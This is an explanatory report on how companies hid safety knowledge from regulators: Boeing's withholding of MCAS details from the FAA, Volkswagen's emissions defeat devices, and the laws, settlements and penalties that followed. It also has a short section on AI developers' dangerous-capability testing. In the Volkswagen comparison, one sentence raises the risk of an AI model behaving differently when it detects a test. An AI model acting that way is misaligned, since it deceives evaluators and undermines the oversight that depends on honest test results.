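# Corporate concealment of safety knowledge from regulators, from Boeing's 737 MAX to Volkswagen's emissions defeat devices

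## Why do regulators depend on what companies tell them?

Corporate concealment of safety knowledge occurs when a company hides a known danger in its product from the government agency that regulates it. The best-known recent cases come from transport. Boeing misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about MCAS, software on its 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose emissions controls worked fully in laboratory tests but not on the road. General Motors knew of a dangerous ignition switch before it told the US car-safety regulator, and the Japanese supplier Takata falsified test data on air-bag inflators that could explode.

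In each case, officials relied largely on evidence that companies had supplied. Many regulated industries work this way, so an agency's sound decisions depend on the company's candor, which means telling the agency the truth, without misleading gaps, about facts it needs to do its job.

### Who tests the product

Drug approval shows this dependence clearly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, but its drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The company tests the drug in the laboratory, in animals and then in people, and sends the results to a team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists for review. The agency generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, to guard against chance or bias in a single trial. Reviewers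 sometimes reach a different conclusion from the company after studying the same data, but they can hardly do so for a trial they have never seen.

Carmakers also do much of their own testing under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. A driver runs the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for vehicles, following a fixed schedule of speeds and accelerations. The EPA audits the manufacturers' data and retests some vehicles in its own laboratory. It confirms roughly 15% of all fuel economy results, according to EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. A repeat test will catch a misreported number but not a car that behaves differently outside the laboratory, a weakness that Volkswagen exploited.

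For crash safety, the US government does even less in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator. Dealers can sell a new model without an official approving it first. The law requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" in certifying their vehicles.

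In aviation, company employees also do part of the regulator's job. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, a unit inside Boeing does certification work on the FAA's behalf. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an aircraft is safe to operate, for all its 737 MAX and 787 airplanes (FAA, 2026). The agency had taken that power away for the MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality.

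The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, to deal with a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, according to a Department of Transportation inspector general's audit reported in The Columbian, a Washington state newspaper. The FAA describes the unit as independent of the rest of Boeing, but the auditors concluded that its structure did not ensure enough independence. They also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

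Regulators have decent reasons to delegate. The company designs the product and has to test it anyway, and an agency that repeated all that work would need a second set of laboratories and a second workforce. The FAA also has some evidence that delegation can work. For eight months, Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA saw comparable production quality whichever of them signed. This is reassuring about the final check on a finished airplane, but it is little evidence about whether a company will volunteer an awkward fact about a design, which was the problem with the MAX.

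### Three duties

A company can fail a regulator by lying, by telling a half-truth, or by staying silent about a hazard, and the law treats these differently. Suppose a manufacturer tests a new brake ten times and the brake fails twice. If the company tells the agency that the brake passed every test, it has lied. If it reports the eight successes and omits the two failures, it has told a half-truth, because the statement is accurate but the omission makes it misleading. If it sends nothing because nobody asked, it has only been silent.

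The duty not to lie is the broadest. The federal false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something that matters to its work. It covers drug companies, airlines and private citizens alike, even when they are not under oath.

The duty not to mislead by omission rests partly on the same law, which also punishes anyone who "conceals or covers up by any trick, scheme or device" an important fact, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. The law also covers half-truths, but only where the speaker has a duty to speak the truth, according to *Concealment*, a page from the department's archived manual for prosecutors. So the brake company that reported only its good results might or might not be guilty, depending largely on what the agency's rules and forms required it to disclose.

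A company has to report a known hazard unasked only if a particular law requires it to, usually by a deadline. Carmakers, for example, must notify NHTSA when they find a safety-related defect. In an industry without such a requirement, a company can withhold a bad test result without breaking any reporting law, provided it says nothing misleading.

### Materiality and intent

A false statement to an agency is a crime only if it is material and the person who makes it means to deceive.

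A fact is material if it is capable of influencing the regulator's decision, even if it did not change it. A company that lies about a brake test cannot defend itself by showing that the official never read the letter or would have approved the brake anyway. The Department of Justice's *Materiality*, another page of the archived manual, gives the example of a passport applicant who lies about name, identity and citizenship, all of which bear on whether the State Department should issue the passport. The fact need not concern the main issue, but it must carry some weight in the decision. Since the Supreme Court's 1995 ruling in *United States v. Gaudin*, the jury has had to find materiality beyond a reasonable doubt. The best evidence usually comes from the officials who made the decision, who must explain to the jury what they would have done with information they never had.

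Intent is harder to prove. The statute covers acts done "knowingly and willfully", so an honest mistake is not a crime, even if it was careless. Under the Department of Justice's older guidance, *Knowingly and Willfully*, prosecutors must show a design to mislead, but not an intent to cheat anyone out of money or property. That guidance also set a lower bar for "willfully". The department later conceded that a defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions*.

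Under US law, a company is criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job if the employee meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. A written policy against the conduct does not necessarily protect the company. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, which guides federal prosecutors in cases involving companies, cites a 1985 case against Automated Medical Laboratories. The company argued that a subsidiary's employee had acted out of personal ambition, but the appeals court upheld the company's conviction, reasoning that the employee's career depended on the company doing well and having no difficulties with the FDA. By that reasoning, a few employees who mislead an agency to keep a project on schedule can make the whole company guilty.

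### Civil penalties and criminal charges

Most breaches of safety rules never reach a criminal court. An agency can instead seek a civil penalty, which is paid in money and carries no criminal record. As of October 2025, for example, NHTSA can seek up to $27,168 per violation from a carmaker that fails to report a defect. In a civil case the government usually has to show only that a violation was more likely than not, and many statutes do not require it to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

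The Justice Department brings criminal charges and must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. A criminal fine may be larger than a civil or regulatory penalty, but for a big company the conviction itself can matter more, because it may lead the government to bar the firm from federal contracts or from programs such as public health care. The department tells its prosecutors to consider whether a civil or regulatory penalty would be adequate, and how likely the regulator is to impose one. Criminal and regulatory cases over the same conduct can also proceed at the same time.

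### How a corporate criminal case ends

Prosecutors may decline to charge a company even when they have the evidence to do so. If they go ahead, the case can end in one of the following ways.

| Outcome | Does the government file charges? | Does the company get a conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Yes | Only if it loses |
| Guilty plea | Yes | Yes |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Yes, and later drops them if the company meets set conditions | No, unless it breaks the agreement and prosecutors then win the case |
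| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | No, as long as the company meets set conditions | No, unless it breaks the agreement and prosecutors then charge it and win |

Under a DPA or an NPA, the company typically pays a fine, promises reforms and agrees to commit no more crimes. The agreement usually lasts two or three years, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime* by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which regards these deals as a way for companies to escape the justice system. The Justice Department defends them as a "middle ground" between a conviction, which can hurt employees, pensioners and investors who had no part in the crime, and dropping the case, which may let a guilty company off altogether. But the department discourages giving the same company successive agreements.

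Deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) are less common than their fame suggests. From 2012 to 2021 there were on average 38 a year, compared with 136 corporate convictions (Haugh and McCartney 2024). But the money is concentrated in them. In 2021 the average agreement brought in about $142 million, compared with about $11 million for other corporate criminal cases. Large firms seem more likely than small ones to get an agreement instead of a conviction.

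A plea agreement, DPA or NPA normally comes with a statement of facts, an account of the crime that the company and the prosecutors have both accepted. The department wants one in every such deal where possible, and it publishes the agreements except in unusual circumstances. The statement is often the best public record of what a company knew and when, but because it is negotiated, it may omit matters the two sides could not agree on. The deal does not normally stop prosecutors from charging the company's managers or engineers.

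Some settlements also require a compliance monitor, an outsider paid by the company to check that it reforms. Under department guidance, prosecutors should consider a monitor when a company's internal controls are weak or untested, but should not use one as a punishment. Monitors report regularly to the prosecutors, who can end the arrangement early or extend it if more misconduct turns up.

Monitors are becoming rarer. In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all criminal cases except antitrust. Companies that report their own wrongdoing, cooperate and repair the damage will now normally avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. Those that report themselves and cooperate fully will not have to take a monitor either, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide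 Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The policy rewards companies for telling prosecutors about crimes they have already committed, not for telling safety agencies about hazards while there is still time to act.

### The same gap in artificial intelligence

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though each law that uses the term sets its own threshold. These companies run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or assisting with biological weapons. Testers often remove the model's usual safeguards first to learn the most it can do. A dangerous-capability finding is a result showing that the model could help cause such harm. An internal risk judgment is the company's own estimate or opinion of how dangerous its models are or will become, such as a forecast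 by its safety staff about next year's model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a "major knowledge gap" between AI companies and governments. They expect it to widen because companies often use their strongest models internally without releasing them. An agency that doubts a carmaker can buy the car and drive it, but it can't get an unreleased model to test in the same way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but people disagree about how much those laws capture.

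The older cases therefore raise questions that matter outside aviation and car manufacturing. What did Boeing and Volkswagen hide, and from which officials? Which laws made the deception a crime, and when does silence or a half-truth break them? When must a company report a hazard that nobody has asked about, and what happens if it destroys the evidence? Have personal liability for executives, protection for whistleblowers or the settlements made companies any more candid? And if an AI developer's own tests reveal a danger that no government knows about, does it have to tell anyone?

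## What did Boeing keep from the FAA about the 737 MAX?

Boeing hid a change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's nose-lowering software, from the FAA office that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, including those around takeoff and landing, but the office believed it worked only in an extreme high-speed turn. The company admitted this in January 2021 in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which settled a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

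In the agreement's statement of facts, Boeing and the prosecutors attributed the deception to two employees. Families of people killed in the two MAX crashes, House investigators and the Department of Transportation's inspector general have described a wider failure.

### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new version of a rival's aircraft. To save fuel, it used larger engines than those on the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Because of the engines' size and position under the wings, the nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew-like turn at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Airline passengers would not normally experience such a turn, but the FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in it.

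Boeing's fix, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots. Under the original design, it could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing later let it activate at nearly all the speeds the MAX flew, from about Mach 0.2 to Mach 0.8, whenever the aircraft registered a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Airliners fly slowly mostly near the ground, where pilots have little height to recover from a mistake.

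MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

### Why lighter training was worth money

Before US airlines could fly the MAX, the FAA had to decide whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards and how much training its pilots needed. Separate groups, with different staff and reporting lines, made the two decisions.

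The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) compared the MAX with the NG to decide what level of "differences training" pilots needed, from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. It published its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also contained information about the aircraft's systems that Boeing had to include in US airlines' manuals and training materials. If the report left out a system, pilots might never read about it.

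Boeing wanted pilots to need no more than Level B training, which they could complete in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D training generally required a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and took pilots away from flights that earned money. Lighter training gave airlines that already flew the NG a reason to buy the MAX rather than switch to a competitor. Southwest Airlines, an important early customer, did not want its pilots to need any simulator training, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million, and prosecutors used that figure to set its fine.

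The staff who dealt with the AEG felt this pressure. In November 2014 a Boeing technical pilot wrote to a colleague that "nothing can jepordize [sic] level b". The next month the colleague predicted that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

### What the two pilots knew and wrote

Those two men belonged to Boeing's 737 MAX Flight Technical Team, which was responsible for giving the AEG everything relevant to its report. A separate Boeing group dealt with the FAA on airworthiness. The agreement does not name the two pilots, but the team's leader was Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot. Forkner was not a party to the agreement, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud, so the account that follows is Boeing's admission, not his.

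In June 2015 Forkner and other Boeing employees told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. That matched the design at the time, but Boeing later widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could activate. In August 2016 the AEG, unaware of the change, provisionally chose Level B pilot training. Forkner told colleagues that the program's managers were "VERY happy" and noted that the approval assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

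On November 10, 2016, Forkner discussed a possible change to another part of the flight controls. He warned that telling the regulators about a new difference from the NG "would be a huge threat" to the training decision.

Five days later, while flying a MAX simulator, he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He messaged his colleague about it and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". That was a fair comment on the 2015 briefing. The conspiracy Boeing admitted began then, because both men now knew that the AEG had relied on outdated information and that they were responsible for correcting it.

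Boeing employees had several chances to tell the FAA that MCAS could operate in a wider range of conditions. Soon after Forkner's simulator flight, an employee of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group asked him about it, and he kept quiet about the wider range. Around the same time, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to him that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns and suggested specialists he could ask for more detail.

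On November 17 the AEG sent Boeing a draft of its report, and Forkner asked his colleagues to check it for "glaring issues". Boeing returned the draft five days later with his proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. He argued that the system was outside the "normal operating envelope", the conditions of ordinary flight. In January 2017 he reminded the AEG by email to "Delete MCAS", which he described as "way outside" that envelope.

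The AEG had earlier agreed to leave MCAS out because it thought airline pilots would never encounter it in ordinary flight. Boeing repeated that reason, leading the group to believe it was still true. The AEG removed all information about MCAS from its report and published it on July 5, 2017, requiring only Level B training. Two days later, a Boeing employee emailed the approved report to at least two major US airlines, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), the charging document. US airlines' manuals and training materials for the MAX contained no information about MCAS.

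After the first crash, Forkner's colleague, who had by then succeeded him as chief technical pilot, told an AEG employee that he had not known about MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to give the AEG a misleading presentation, which described the removal of MCAS from the report as "discussed and agreed on" by the two sides and left out the 2016 messages.

### Which FAA officials knew

According to the statement of facts, other Boeing staff had told only the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the wider range, not the AEG. The Justice Department gave the disclosure to airworthiness officials as one reason for not imposing a compliance monitor. It also concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

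The inspector general found that even the FAA's airworthiness side knew only part of what Boeing had done. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had changed MCAS in 2016, but key certification engineers said they did not, and Boeing filed no documents with the FAA detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). One FAA engineer reviewed the safety assessment and recommended handing oversight of MCAS to Boeing without knowing that Boeing had made it more powerful. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version because Boeing was still updating the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

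| FAA staff | Role in approving the MAX | Did they know about the change to MCAS? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test pilots | Flew the aircraft in the last months of certification | Yes |
| Certification engineers | Reviewed the design against safety standards | Key engineers said they did not |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training and the content of its report | No |

Boeing also briefed various FAA staff about the change but minimized its significance, according to the inspector general's later audit (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). So the department was right that Boeing had told someone else at the FAA, but this is weak evidence that the rest of the company was open with the agency.

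The FAA's own test pilots could also have told the AEG about the new design. The inspector general blamed poor communication "both between Boeing and FAA, as well as within FAA", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). But the test pilots had no particular reason to think that the AEG was working from the old design, while Boeing has admitted that its two pilots knew it was.

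### Boeing's other omissions

The inspector general found that Boeing had been playing down MCAS since well before 2016. According to the minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013, company officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system, because the FAA might require more pilot training for a new one. Boeing gave few details about MCAS in its first meetings with the agency.

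Boeing also kept two safety analyses from the FAA. In one, its engineers concluded that the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor could be "catastrophic", but accepted the risk because they thought such a failure extremely unlikely. Boeing treated this analysis as an internal document that it did not have to submit. The other, done after the 2016 change, classed an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

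These omissions may have mattered as much as the deleted paragraph in the AEG's report. An FAA engineer who read that a single sensor could cause a catastrophe, and that safety depended on a four-second reaction, could have asked for a different design. But nobody has shown that the people who withheld those analyses meant to deceive the FAA. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the agency had followed the established certification process, which left much to Boeing's judgment.

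### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that a mechanic had installed the day before was giving false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to bring it back up.

The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know.

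This near miss partly supports both sides of the argument about training. An existing procedure could stop MCAS, as Boeing insisted after the crash. But pilots first had to work out what was happening amid multiple alarms, and the aircraft's manuals did not mention the system.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. As in the Lion Air crash, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, in this case four times. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a rescue diver died while searching for the Lion Air victims. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, and it did not return to service in the United States for more than 20 months.

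Boeing did not admit that its deception caused the crashes. The statement of facts says only that MCAS activated on both flights and "may have played a role". But in October 2022, a federal court in Texas ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of the dead, which made them crime victims with legal rights in the case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. House investigators also cited other causes, including Boeing's faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would react, and reported allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines.

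### The families' account

In July 2024, victims' relatives opposed a plea deal that prosecutors had proposed with Boeing and gave the court their own version of events, *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024). They kept most of the official text but dated the conspiracy from May 2013 instead of November 2016 and said that it involved Boeing employees beyond the two pilots. The inspector general's account of the June 2013 meeting is consistent with an early start, but outsiders cannot check the exact date because much of the evidence the families cited is redacted.

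The families also described a simulator test in late 2012, before the AEG had heard anything about MCAS. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, long enough to have lost a real aircraft. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or its own customers.

Much of the filing concerns the 19 weeks between the crashes. On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing how a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, but the bulletin did not name MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Later that month a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS was "just a little bit of software". The pilots' representatives were angry that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed.

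The families say responsibility extended to Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive. By mid-November he knew that a company safety board had classed the MCAS problem as an "airplane safety issue" and that engineers were redesigning the software. He suggested removing the redesign from a draft press release. In the published version, Boeing instead assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". In January 2019 Boeing's lawyers told him about Forkner's 2016 message. He found it "concerning" but took no steps to learn more.

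These details come largely from orders that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, issued against Boeing and Muilenburg in 2022, so they have firmer support than the redacted passages. They are good evidence that Boeing's leaders misled the public after the first crash. It is less certain that Muilenburg joined a conspiracy to deceive the AEG, because the AEG had published its training decision more than a year before the press release, which was not addressed to it. The families argued, as a more modest alternative, that he was willfully ignorant.

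They also disputed how much Boeing had gained. They estimated $2.6 billion, based on 330 deliveries through 2018 at a profit of $7.9 million each, while the department estimated $243.6 million. Their calculation assumes that all of those sales resulted from the deception, which is hard to prove, since some airlines might have bought the aircraft even if it had required simulator training. But the department's figure covers only the training cost that Boeing saved and excludes any sales it would have lost without the deception.

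### The FAA's own failures

After an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing for its lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". They attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to police. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

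The inspector general also found that in late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By March 2017 there were 91 plans, and the FAA had delegated all of them. It also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. The reviewers concluded that nobody could fully understand the system from the safety assessment Boeing had supplied. Their report was still going through management when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, and the FAA never finalized it.

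FAA leaders sometimes declined to act on what they did know. In a letter to the inspector general, House committee chairs DeFazio and Larsen wrote that the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, and that Boeing concealed this from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. They complained that the FAA had refused to exercise proper oversight over Boeing's conduct. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

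The FAA's failures made Boeing's silence more dangerous but don't explain it. The Department of Transportation's general counsel wrote in reply to the inspector general that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers".

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires any company that applies for or holds a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, to give the agency safety-critical information about any large airliner. This includes the operation and possible failures of any system, such as MCAS, that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also includes failures that the company expects could be hazardous or catastrophic, and poor handling that meets the standard only with added software. The company must also report anything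 it later learns that would materially alter its submission. A knowing violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

Had this law applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the wider range and the catastrophic failure it had identified. The AEG might still not have heard, because Boeing would have owed the information to the FAA as a whole, which would then have had to pass it on. The Act partly addresses this by requiring flight manuals to describe such systems and explain what to do when they fail. Under that rule, Boeing and the AEG could not have kept MCAS out of the manuals by agreeing to "Delete MCAS."

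Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but under tighter rules. For critical design features, the FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates any finding that the design complies with the rules. That check would likely have covered the four-second assumption. The FAA must also approve the individual Boeing employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and Boeing supervisors face penalties for interfering with them.

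The U.S. Code bars the FAA from publishing safety information that companies submit voluntarily or under one subsection of the Act. This may encourage companies to share bad news, but airlines, pilots and passengers must then rely on the FAA to act on it.

The FAA has carried out several parts of the Act. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programs for finding and controlling hazards. In February of that year, an expert panel required by the Act reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for managers to retaliate against employees who did the FAA's work.

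In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General judged the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's manufacturing problems "not effective" in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

In 2021 the FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit of the MAX's certification, but two were still open in mid-2026, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. One concerns the Changed Product Rule, which governs how far an updated version of an older aircraft must meet current standards. The other is for the FAA to require its Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) to document approvals formally, and to expand the written guidance on how the group prepares its reports.

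## How did Volkswagen deceive emissions regulators?

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the government's emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the level US standards allowed. The company hid the software from two regulators, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), for more than six years. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes the fullest account, a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true.

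### How the software recognized a test

The EPA publishes the driving schedule for its dynamometer test, so a carmaker knows in advance how its car will be driven at each moment. When Volkswagen's software detected the test's driving patterns, it ran the car in what engineers called "dyno mode", which met the NOx limit. Otherwise the car ran in "street mode", with much weaker emissions controls.

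Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode, the setting meant for emissions tests, on ordinary roads. Volkswagen had not designed the 2.0-liter cars to run that way for long, and it strained the exhaust system. The engineers changed the software so that every car started in street mode and switched only when the software detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, because a car on a dynamometer spins its wheels while nobody steers.

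A senior manager approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013. Volkswagen put it in new cars and then added it to older ones through software updates during maintenance. It told regulators and customers that the updates would improve the cars, so owners unknowingly got a more precise cheating system.

Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, which built the larger 3.0-liter engines, used a different method. Cars with these engines injected AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust to break down NOx. The software reduced the dose when the car was not being tested.

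### Why engineers chose to cheat

Diesel engines produce a lot of NOx because they burn fuel at high temperatures with plenty of spare air. Engineers can reduce NOx by feeding some exhaust back into the engine to cool the combustion, but this makes more soot, which clogs the filter. They can instead remove NOx from the exhaust, which takes extra equipment and either more fuel or a supply of AdBlue.

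New US limits, which applied in full from model year 2007, made these compromises harder. Volkswagen was developing a new engine so it could sell many more diesels in America. In 2006, supervisors realized they could not design a diesel that both met the NOx limit and attracted enough American buyers.

With its Audi engines, Volkswagen traded emissions compliance for ordinary conveniences. Using enough AdBlue all the time would have required more frequent workshop visits and a larger tank, which would have taken up trunk space. The cars' technology could meet the limit, as it did in every official test, but Volkswagen did not want to sell cars with these drawbacks.

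Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues that the Audi software that gave Volkswagen the idea was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to cheat the test, and that they could not use it in that form in the United States. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development for the VW brand. At a November meeting, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007.

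### What Volkswagen told the EPA

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for each group of vehicles in each model year. Its application must include test results, and it must describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. If a device weakens the controls in normal driving, the EPA treats it as a defeat device and will not certify the car, with narrow exceptions such as for devices that prevent damage to the vehicle.

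Volkswagen had a legal duty to disclose its defeat device software without being asked, and it broke that duty every model year. Its employees met EPA and CARB staff and described the diesel technology in detail, but did not tell them that the engine could not pass emissions tests without the software. Supervisors knew that they could not sell any of the cars if they disclosed it.

Volkswagen also lied to US Customs. It put a label on each engine stating that the car complied with emissions rules, and Customs relied on those labels to let the cars in.

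### The road tests and the cover story

In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested diesel cars on real roads, using portable equipment to measure their exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the study. Two of the three cars tested this way were Volkswagens with the 2.0-liter engine, and they emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit that applied in the official test.

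The study found a problem but did not identify its cause. A faulty part or an unusually demanding route might have explained some of the gap, and Volkswagen took advantage of the uncertainty. It set up a task force to answer regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014, the task force gave a manager responsible for product safety an estimate of the fines per vehicle if regulators discovered the software. In October, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems were to blame.

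At the end of 2014 Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. CARB tested updated cars the following spring and found that their NOx emissions had fallen somewhat but were still well above the limit. Regulators kept asking more detailed questions and threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which would have prevented the company from selling them.

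On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that would have continued the concealment. An employee did not follow it and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On September 3, a supervisor formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but pretended that he had not known about it before. Meanwhile, some employees were deleting documents. The EPA made the violation public on September 18.

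Volkswagen employees misled the two agencies for about 18 months after the road tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

### How the deception differed from Boeing's

MCAS behaved the same way no matter who was flying, so an FAA official in the right simulator session could have noticed its wider range, as Boeing's own pilot did.

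Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, so the EPA's repeat tests only made the false results look more reliable. Evaluators of AI models face a similar risk if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Prosecutors could also show intent more easily against Volkswagen than against Boeing. In Boeing's case, they had to rely on messages showing when two pilots learned that a once-accurate description was out of date. Volkswagen's engineers had written software designed to detect official tests, and their supervisors had approved it over colleagues' objections. Volkswagen's deception also involved far more people, including six supervisors, and lasted nearly a decade.

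### The guilty plea and the penalties

Boeing avoided a conviction in 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to the following crimes.

| Felony | Law | What Volkswagen admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 18 U.S.C. 371 | Agreeing to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's US customers, and to violate the Clean Air Act |
| Obstruction of justice | 18 U.S.C. 1512(c) | Destroying documents about the emissions cheating |
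| Importing goods by false statements | 18 U.S.C. 542 | Falsely telling US Customs that the cars met emissions rules |

The criminal fine was $2.8 billion, far below the $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion that federal sentencing guidelines suggested. Prosecutors calculated that range from a loss of about $8.5 billion, which they had already halved because either side might have lost a contested sentencing hearing. They multiplied the loss by two to four, based partly on the involvement or willful ignorance of high-level staff and on the obstruction of justice.

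Because Volkswagen cooperated with the investigation, the U.S. Department of Justice took about 20% off the bottom of the fine range, which left roughly $13.7 billion. It then credited the company for $11 billion that it had already agreed to pay to car owners and into a fund for reducing NOx pollution. Volkswagen received the discount even though it had not voluntarily reported the crime to prosecutors. Its employees had also destroyed evidence, but the company disclosed this and recovered many of the files.

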